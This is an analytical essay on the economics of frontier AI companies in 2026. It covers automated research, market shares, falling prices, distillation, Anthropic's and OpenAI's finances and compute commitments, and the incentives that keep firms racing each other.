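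AI already does a good deal of research work, according to figures from the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

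Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a standard test, models rewrite the training code of a small AI model to make it run faster. Anthropic's best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a strong one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

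Such gains do not speed up a whole project by the same factor. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four for writing code, four for running experiments and two for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents did all the coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks. If they also made all the decisions instantly, it would take four, because the supply of chips limits how fast the experiments can run. The company would then work 2.5 times as fast, and even a much cleverer model could not improve on that unless it found a way to learn as much from fewer experiments.

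OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. It reports that planning was still a minimal part of agents' work, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic also accepts that the supply of chips and electricity could hold back progress, or that returns to scale could diminish, but it thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has begun to level off.

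If compute is the bottleneck, the company with the most chips should gain most from automated research. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000, which comes to $1.75 million over 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that usage has recently been growing at that rate. Costs like these make research more like the fixed cost F in the earlier example, which a company with large sales can bear more easily. But a rich rival such as Google could match an advantage in compute by buying more of it, whereas it could not match a secret discovery that way.

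A company also can't tell from data about its own speed-up whether its lead is compounding. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work twice as fast, the frontier advances twice as fast and their order may not change. One of them can pull away only if its internal tools stay better than its rivals'. Selling a model makes this harder, because competitors can then use it, or copy parts of it, for their own research. A company that keeps its best model to itself protects its lead but gives up the revenue, unless it can turn the faster research into products that sell.

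Mowshowitz paraphrases Anthropic's prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. This may not be a forecast, because companies have legal reasons to describe threats to their business fully in a prospectus. The warning also does not depend on a winner-take-all market. If its rivals automated their research and doubled their pace, Anthropic would fall behind without automation even if none of those rivals pulled away from the others. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but each company could feel bound to attempt it to avoid falling behind, even if it expects no lasting lead.

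## What market shares, prices and switching show

The market for AI models has so far not behaved like a winner-take-all market, in which the leading company's share would tend to grow and a company that fell behind would rarely win back its customers. How far it is from having a single winner depends on which customers one looks at and what one counts.

### Consumer assistants

OpenAI's ChatGPT is still the most popular AI assistant, but its share has fallen. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT received about 76% of worldwide visits to AI assistants' websites in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. Visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly level while the total grew, and Google's Gemini gained most of the share that ChatGPT lost. Citing later Similarweb figures, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has since recovered slightly.

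| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Website visits, June 2025** | 76% | under 9% | about 2% |
| **Website visits, May 2026** | 53% | 27–28% | nearly 9% |
| **Website visits, October 2026** | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| **Assistant apps, May 2026** | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

The app figures, from the market research firm Sensor Tower, show ChatGPT's market share below half for the first time. Hale (2026) also reported this in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

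Market shares look very different when measured by how often people use the assistants. The research firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions on six assistants' websites and apps in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The six had 76 billion sessions that month. Similarweb put website visits at an average of only 9.5 billion a month in the year to May, so most use probably takes place in apps, which website figures don't cover.

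App figures that count users can also mislead. Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT 20 times a month, and 50 of them also open Gemini four times. If people who use both apps are counted once for each, ChatGPT has two-thirds of the users but 91% of the sessions.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives an "effective number" of companies. Measured by website visits, the effective number of consumer assistants rose from about 1.7 in June 2025 to 2.6 in October 2026. Measured by Graphite's count of sessions, it is still only about 1.5, which is close to a market with one winner.

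The sources also disagree about exact shares. PPC Land gives ChatGPT 86.6% of web traffic in January 2025, while *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, from The Decoder, gives it 75.7% in February 2025. Both used Similarweb's figures, which probably covered different sets of sites. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI's Grok had 15.2% of the app market early in the year, but Sensor Tower put every company outside the top three below 5% in May. Similarweb also sells tools for tracking brands across several assistants, so it benefits if marketers think the market is fragmented. The direction of change is still fairly clear, since every count covering more than one date shows ChatGPT's rivals gaining between early 2025 and early 2026.

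Similarweb attributes Gemini's gains to Google's ability to put it in front of people who already use Google's search engine, Android phones and office software, so a better model was probably not the main reason. Gemini reached a billion monthly users in August 2026, about ten weeks after ChatGPT did, and that figure leaves out people who come across Google's AI in search results or Gmail.

Many people who try a new assistant keep the old one. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD AI team's analysis of web traffic, covers only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because users of other chatbots almost always visit one of the three as well. But new users seem to have become more loyal. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%.

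### Businesses and programmers

Reliable market share figures for business customers are harder to find, because suppliers keep usage records private and investors run many of the surveys. Menlo Ventures, for example, publishes a widely cited estimate of business spending on AI models and has invested in Anthropic.

Researchers therefore rely heavily on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. It publishes how many tokens each model handles. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and suppliers charge by the token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined these figures with records of which models each firm used on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Three of the four economists work for Microsoft or Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

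The company with the largest share on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year. Google then rose to just over 40%, and from late August xAI took a large share from both with a model for programmers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached 20% at its peak.

Programming made up nearly half of recent use. Successive Claude models led that category until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them. Programming had a concentration score between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three companies with equal shares, while translation scored close to 8,000. The score for all uses combined was much lower because different companies led in different kinds of work. This looks like Sutton's exception, in which many companies survive by each leading a niche.

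Use has spread further across developers in 2026. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) calculates that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Chinese open-weight models account for much of the change. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 1% in 2024 to more than 60% in May 2026, according to CNBC figures repeated in PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* (2026).

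Shares of tokens can differ from shares of spending, though, because prices vary. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their owners can license, handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at six times the price of open ones. That gave them about 96% of the spending. If prices still differed sixfold in May 2026, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens would have received 20% of the spending.

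OpenRouter also handles only a small share of AI use. Nagle and Yue estimate that it has just under 1% of the market for inference, and *AI Premium*, a later study, estimates that it processes about 2% of the world's tokens. Its customers are unusual too, since most are app developers and young companies. Established businesses may behave differently, but accounts of what they do conflict. The chief executive of Databricks, which sells a platform for running AI models, says that businesses now use cheap open models by default and use Claude or GPT only when they have to. YipitData, which sells market data to investors, finds that large businesses still prefer frontier models.

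### Customers can switch but mostly use one model

Changing supplier is easy apart from the testing and approvals described earlier. Most suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often switch by editing two lines of code, as Dubach points out in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*.

Few firms divide their work evenly among models. In the Azure records, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave one model more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting. The records count models rather than suppliers, so a firm that used two OpenAI models appears to be multi-homing even though it had one supplier. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure during the period, and the records exclude anything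 a firm bought elsewhere.

This pattern makes a lead more valuable than true multi-homing would. If every firm split its work among three suppliers, a slightly better model might gain a few percentage points of each firm's use. But a firm that uses one model for nearly everything and can switch easily may move almost all its business at once. The market can still have several large suppliers, because firms have different needs and review their choice at different times.

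But customers don't all switch whenever a better model appears. Demirer and colleagues tracked usage on OpenRouter for the 20 days before and after each of several model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about as much as use of the new model rose, and Anthropic charged almost the same for both. An earlier Claude release had little effect on use of OpenAI's and Google's models. Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use without displacing other models.

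Anthropic was therefore mostly replacing its own sales, as in Arrow's replacement effect. Fear of losing those customers later would explain the release better than any immediate gain. But 20 days is too short to detect customers leaving gradually, and other events in those weeks could have affected the figures. Over all of 2025, OpenRouter's users did move between companies.

### Cheaper capability at a steady price

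The price of a given level of capability has fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model that matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and found that its price fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks. The OECD's index of language model prices, which also adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. The index fell much more slowly, but it covers the whole market, while the first figure follows whichever model is cheapest.

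*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), the successor to the first paper, again reports a roughly thousandfold fall in prices. Passages from it quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* attribute the fall to competition, more efficient hardware, and better designs and training methods that need less computation. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), competition became the main cause in May 2024.

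Customers have spent some of the savings on more capable models. Through 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed at about $1 per million tokens that a model read and moved between $2 and $4 per million that it wrote, as users kept switching to more capable models and suppliers often priced a new model about the same as the one it replaced. YipitData reports that the average price then fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026, as developers turned to cheaper models.

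When prices fall for old capability but hold steady for new capability, a company earns more by staying at the frontier. Suppose a new model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to run. A year later, rivals sell the same capability for $2.50, and the cost of running it has fallen to $2. A company with nothing newer now has a margin of 50 cents instead of $6. A company with a new frontier model can again charge $10, pay $4 and keep $6. The new model earns $5.50 more per million tokens than the old one would, although the company's margin is no higher than it was the year before.

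Owners of closed models rarely cut the price of an old model and instead lose sales to newer ones. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the market, up from 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

Being at the frontier is rewarded in only part of the market, because many customers don't need the best model. In December 2025 the most capable model scored above 0.7 on an index of test results, but nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A company slightly behind the frontier could do good business as long as it could match the prices of open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues found to be almost 90% cheaper than closed models with similar scores.

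### How quickly rivals catch up

Models now lead in capability for less time. Demirer and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed at the top of that index for about a year. Since April 2024 the top position has changed hands more often, usually after a smaller improvement. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price point rose from two to eight in three years. A model typically keeps such a position for only a few months.

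Raman and colleagues examined how rivals catch up, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess, so if one model is 150 points ahead of another, people should prefer its answers about 70% of the time. The study covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

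For 12 developers with enough releases, the researchers compared how much each new model improved in a category with how far its developer had trailed the best rival. Developers improved by 4.8 points more for every additional 10 points they trailed. The effect was strongest among weaker models. Chance could explain part of it, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers' checks suggest that chance does not explain all of it.

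Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times, so the gaps did not shrink just because leading companies released more models.

Similar overall ratings have not made the models interchangeable. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's performance in each category with what the developer's general strength and the category's difficulty would predict. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, performance was consistently above or consistently below expectation in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. These differences grew and then shrank, so specialisation may protect companies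 less in future.

The ratings may also exaggerate the convergence. People who compare two short answers can't easily tell which model would do better on a week of engineering work. If both answers are good enough, the ratings end up close even when the models differ on harder tasks. The site also rates only those models that companies have chosen to show the public.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is even harder to measure. Dubach cites a finding from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that the gap fell from 8% to 1.7% on the same leaderboard in one year. The zero point of the leaderboard's scale is arbitrary, so the percentages alone mean little. If the leader had about 1,400 points, a gap of 1.7% would be 24 points, and people would prefer the leader's answers about 53% of the time. Doctorow estimated in September 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, which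 is easier to interpret but depends on the tasks compared.

### Copying from the leader

Distillation helps a follower catch up quickly because it saves some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The leader can't completely prevent distillation while it sells access to its model.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

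Whether followers keep up by copying or through their own research affects what would happen if the leading companies slowed down. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If it keeps up only by copying, it would stall at about the leader's level once the leader stopped, because it would have nothing new to copy. If it could make the same progress through its own research, it would overtake the leader after four months. American companies that cite Chinese rivals as a reason to keep going therefore have a weaker case if those rivals depend on copying.

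If a company could stop rivals from copying its models through distillation, it would keep its lead for longer and earn more from each release. The extra revenue would help it recover its research costs, but it would also strengthen the incentive to get ahead.

### Whether short leads weaken the pressure

Shared markets and short leads are evidence against the next AI model winning a company a lasting monopoly. In Gan's model, companies hurry less when a head start is worth less. Turnover on OpenRouter suggests that a head start among developers is worth less than a lasting monopoly would be. A head start may be worth much more among consumers, where ChatGPT launched first and has kept most of the sessions.

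But a short lead can also keep companies building new models. It reduces what they can gain by being ahead, but they still fear losing customers. Suppose being ahead brings a company an extra $1 billion a month, and each new frontier model costs $3 billion. If rivals need four months to catch up, each model earns $4 billion and is worth building. If they need only two, it earns $2 billion and the company would do better to wait. Now suppose that a company without a new model also loses $1 billion a month of its existing profit to rivals. Even a two-month lead is then worth $4 billion, because it also prevents $2 billion in losses, so the company builds the model and has to build another soon afterwards.

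How strongly that fear discourages a pause depends on whether a company can recover after falling behind. Google had been far behind, but its share of visits to assistants tripled in a year, and it overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter within months. A company can evidently survive being a few months behind the frontier if it has large profits from search and advertising, and its own phones and office software through which to win users back. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to fund them while they catch up, and Anthropic would still owe most of its data centre payments.

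## What better models earn and what companies spend on them

If better models pay for themselves, a company would build them even without rivals. Anthropic's prospectus, which the company amended on November 2, 2026 to add third-quarter results, gives the most detailed evidence so far on whether they do.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

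| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| **Compute and infrastructure** | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| **Revenue per dollar of compute** | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| **Adjusted operating margin** | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

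The adjusted figures leave out charitable contributions and employees' pay in shares. On that basis Anthropic made $1.62 billion in the first half, a margin of 10%. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose with the company's. Tully calculates that Anthropic's operations produced about $3.45 billion in cash in those six months, after capital spending.

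The research firm Sacra points out that the compute bill covers more than answering customers' requests, so these ratios don't show what any one model earned. They do set a minimum for how profitable the existing models were as a group. If every chip had been serving customers in the second quarter, Anthropic would have kept 52 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for compute. If some chips were training new models, the existing ones were more profitable than that.

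Anthropic's revenue grew less per extra dollar of compute in the third quarter than in the second. From the first quarter to the second, its compute costs rose by $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or about $3.15 in added revenue for each extra dollar spent on compute. From the second quarter to the third, compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar.

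Part of that fall came from the price of compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost Anthropic $3 billion instead of $5 billion, each extra dollar of compute would have come with $2.34 of revenue. Some of the new chips may also have been training models that were not yet on sale.

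### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts for future compute are far larger than its present bill. Press accounts give very different totals because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **$630 billion** | Seven service agreements and equipment leases in the October prospectus |
| **$750 billion** | An earlier draft, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
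| **About $800 billion** | Commitments in the October prospectus, added up by supplier |
| **$895.4 billion** | All purchase commitments and leases signed by early November |

The first figure is Tully's, and Parekh reported the second from the draft. Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrived at about $800 billion once the prospectus was public. Anthropic left the overall total blank in the October prospectus and filled it in a week later. Some of the increase was new business, such as its commitment to Google's cloud service, which rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that week.

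Tully's finding that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its contracts by value applies only to the seven contracts worth $630 billion, so Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of them. If the $895.4 billion total includes those contracts, the share Anthropic cannot cancel is between about half and four-fifths, depending on the terms of the rest.

Cancellation terms greatly affect how much a company owes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The payments from October 2026 onward total $40 billion, but Anthropic could end the contract after paying less than $4 billion of that.

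### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic must pay $447.5 billion of the total by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The rest is due by 2045. To see what the payments through 2030 require, we can assume that Anthropic's revenue grows at the same rate each quarter from its third-quarter level.

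| Growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Share needed for the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $288 billion | 155% |
| **5%** | $460 billion | 97% |
| **10%** | $756 billion | 59% |
| **15%** | $1,269 billion | 35% |

Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute. To keep the contracts near that share, its revenue would have to grow by about 10% a quarter, or 46% a year, for more than four years. That is slow compared with its recent growth, which was 47% in the third quarter alone, but few companies of that size have grown that fast for so long. At that pace, its annual revenue would reach about $300 billion by 2030.

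At 10% growth, the payments due by September 2027 would take about 80% of revenue in that first year. Anthropic could cover a shortfall for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute than it has ordered, which would require faster growth.

These contracts are a bet on future growth, but not necessarily on monopoly. Anthropic could reach $300 billion a year in revenue in a market that several companies share, if customers' total spending grows enough. But if a rival's better model kept Anthropic's growth to 5% a quarter, the contracts would take nearly all its revenue.

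### The slow third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and monthly growth may have slowed even more sharply. If revenue had grown steadily each month at the second quarter's pace, it would have reached about $5 billion in June. Growth of only 6% a month from there would produce the third-quarter total. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, estimated before the amended filing that Anthropic "barely grew from July to September" (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*).

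Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become weaker relative to the competition. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, some worried about how long its Fable model kept their data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons.

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the same quarter, after a period of slower growth, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. A seasonal lull should have slowed both companies. OpenAI might have grown even faster in another season, so its results don't rule out a lull, but relative quality better explains why the two companies' growth rates moved in opposite directions.

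Price cuts played a smaller part. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. With the same usage but without these cuts and discounts, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Some slowdown was also inevitable, because another year at the second quarter's pace would have taken its revenue to more than $400 billion a quarter.

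If customers punished Anthropic for a lag, they did so mildly. Its share of combined revenue with OpenAI was about 63% in both quarters, so it stopped gaining on OpenAI but did not fall back. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year spent about nine times as much in September as they had 12 months earlier. But a year-long comparison would miss customers who had only just begun to move their work elsewhere. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

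### OpenAI and the technology giants

OpenAI's accounts look much more like a bet on future returns. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to audited figures that journalists obtained. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. That ratio is better than in 2025, but it is improving slowly. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by about $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue, while Anthropic's rose by about 94 cents.

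Investors also have reason to be careful with forecasts based on a company's latest sales. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, some $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A company that loses money on its current sales and still triples its compute budget must expect to earn much more later. Its accounts don't show whether it expects to win most of the market or only to keep its share of a much larger one.

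The largest technology companies can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, mostly in data centres and chips. Microsoft invested $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025 alone. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much.

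Rivalry can make that judgement reasonable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company can build a data centre now or wait a year to see whether demand appears. If it builds and demand doesn't appear, it loses $60 billion. If it waits and demand does appear, a company without rivals loses only a year of extra sales, worth $20 billion. It should build now only if it thinks demand is more than 75% likely. A company with rivals would also lose customers for good, so suppose its total loss from waiting is $100 billion. It should then build now if it thinks demand is more than 37.5% likely.

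Pichai's reasoning therefore fits a company that fears its rivals, but also one that is very confident about demand. Part of this investment serves the frontier companies. About half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic and owns shares in it, recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because those shares rose in value. The giants' spending is thus partly a result of the race between their customers, and some of them profit as both supplier and shareholder when that race speeds up.

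### How much spending would remain without rivals

Anthropic's returns are large enough to give it a reason to build better models even without rivals. A monopolist would also have wanted to spend another $2.2 billion on compute in the second quarter if it expected another $6.8 billion of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, so most of the increase came from new demand or from customers of other suppliers, rather than from customers switching between the two.

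Anthropic's accounts don't show what it would have earned without a new model, so it is harder to work out how much less it would spend if it had no rivals. Suppose a company's accounts show that it earned $17 billion in a quarter after releasing a new model. If rivals would otherwise have cut its income to $9 billion, the new model is worth $8 billion. If the old model would have kept earning $14 billion, because customers were loyal or there were no rivals, the new one is worth only $3 billion.

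The price cuts are one of the few places in the figures where competition may be visible. Nolan suggests that rivals' lower prices may have contributed to the $600 million that Anthropic gave up, though a monopolist might also cut prices to encourage more use. The rush for expensive short-term compute is also ambiguous evidence of competition. A monopolist might have made customers wait for cheaper capacity, or it might have paid extra because the additional sales were still profitable.

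### Pressure from investors and employees

The way companies pay for compute gives them another reason to keep developing more capable models. Suppose a company can reserve a year's capacity for $10 billion, or wait and rent the same capacity at short notice for $16 billion if it needs it. Reserving is cheaper on average if the company is more than 62.5% likely to need the capacity, by its own estimate. Slowing down would save the company $10 billion before it signs the contract, but nothing afterward. Several such purchases, each sensible by itself, leave the company with much less to gain from slowing down.

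A company with fixed contracts can still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research instead of training stronger models, as long as enough money comes in to pay for the chips.

Investors have also paid in advance for growth. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) had calculated that a company worth $2 trillion would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to match the average valuation of large technology companies. For $1.5 trillion, the same method gives $44 billion to $60 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was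 equivalent to about $10 billion a year, before tax and stock-based pay.

Even Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). Anthropic needs less than that to keep its compute contracts near their present share of revenue, so a company that slowed down might be able to pay its bills and still badly disappoint its shareholders.

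Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter seems to have lowered the valuation investors discussed, but it did not keep them from buying the shares. Before that quarter, investors had talked of valuing the company at $2 trillion; by late October, Parekh reports, some were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Prediction markets fell only about 4% when the revenue figure came out, according to Mowshowitz, because traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. Shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

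Suppliers can suffer more. Blodget links steep falls in the shares of CoreWeave and similar companies to Anthropic's slower growth and rising interest rates. These companies borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, assuming that demand for AI would keep soaring. Lenders who see those shares fall may charge more to finance the next data centre, even if the customer who will use it is doing well.

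Pay in shares also gives employees a stake in growth. It cost OpenAI more than a quarter of its revenue in the third quarter. Companies offer so much partly because they are competing for a small number of experienced researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a researcher expected to receive $10 million in shares over the next few years and a pause cut their value by 30%, to $7 million, a rival could make a better offer with $8 million. A company that pauses alone may therefore lose the people it would need to start again.

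Some researchers would accept less money to work somewhere more careful, and a company with a reputation for caution may attract them. Employees who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares also have less reason to worry about the share price and less financial need to stay. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

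### What shareholders cannot do

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot vote out its leaders for going slowly. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the founders' share nor the Trust's carries a right to profit. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and he thinks the Trust serves good governance more than AI safety.

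Shareholders who can't vote can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, which lowers the share price. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to give up about 3.3% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but 6.7% at half that. A lower share price would also make its pay less attractive. This pressure is weak while Anthropic has plenty of cash. Even with no revenue, the money it had in September and the proceeds of the share sale would cover the first year of its compute contracts about three times over. The pressure would grow if revenue stalled and the larger payments due in later years arrived.

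Founders who control their companies can choose how much to spend on AI, and some have used that freedom to spend more. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet, and both companies are among the heaviest investors in AI. Zuckerberg has kept spending even when shareholders objected. Anthropic's founders could accept slower growth for the sake of safety, but they have told investors that they won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

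## Whether companies speed up in response to rivals

If AI companies will slow down only when their whole industry does, their pace depends on their rivals, and they should also speed up when a rival does. Economists have looked for that reaction in other industries for decades, though some of those industries resemble AI more than others.

### Drug companies that kept to their own plans

Textbooks often explain patent races by imagining two drug companies chasing the same molecule. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether real drug companies behave like that. Ten companies, five American and five European, supplied confidential records of their spending on individual research programmes over 20 years. Together they did about a quarter of the world's drug research.

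If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a programme when its rivals did, and a rival's success should have left less to discover. Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of either. In his chapter of the Office of Health Economics book *Risk and Return* (1999), Cockburn reports that a company's spending on a programme one year almost completely predicted its spending the next, and that rivals' spending made no difference, though the original paper reports a weak correlation. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2% more productive, so rivals' discoveries seem to have helped.

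One reason is that the first company to succeed did not capture the whole market. Squibb patented the first ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, in 1977, and nine companies patented others over the next eight years. Being early was still an advantage, since Squibb and Merck, the first two, had 90% of American sales in 1990, as Gilbert notes.

Cockburn cautions that the study covers ten companies and only the discovery stage, not the later development of a drug. Cockburn also points out that the average reaction can be close to zero if one company speeds up when a competitor does and another gives up because it is too far behind.

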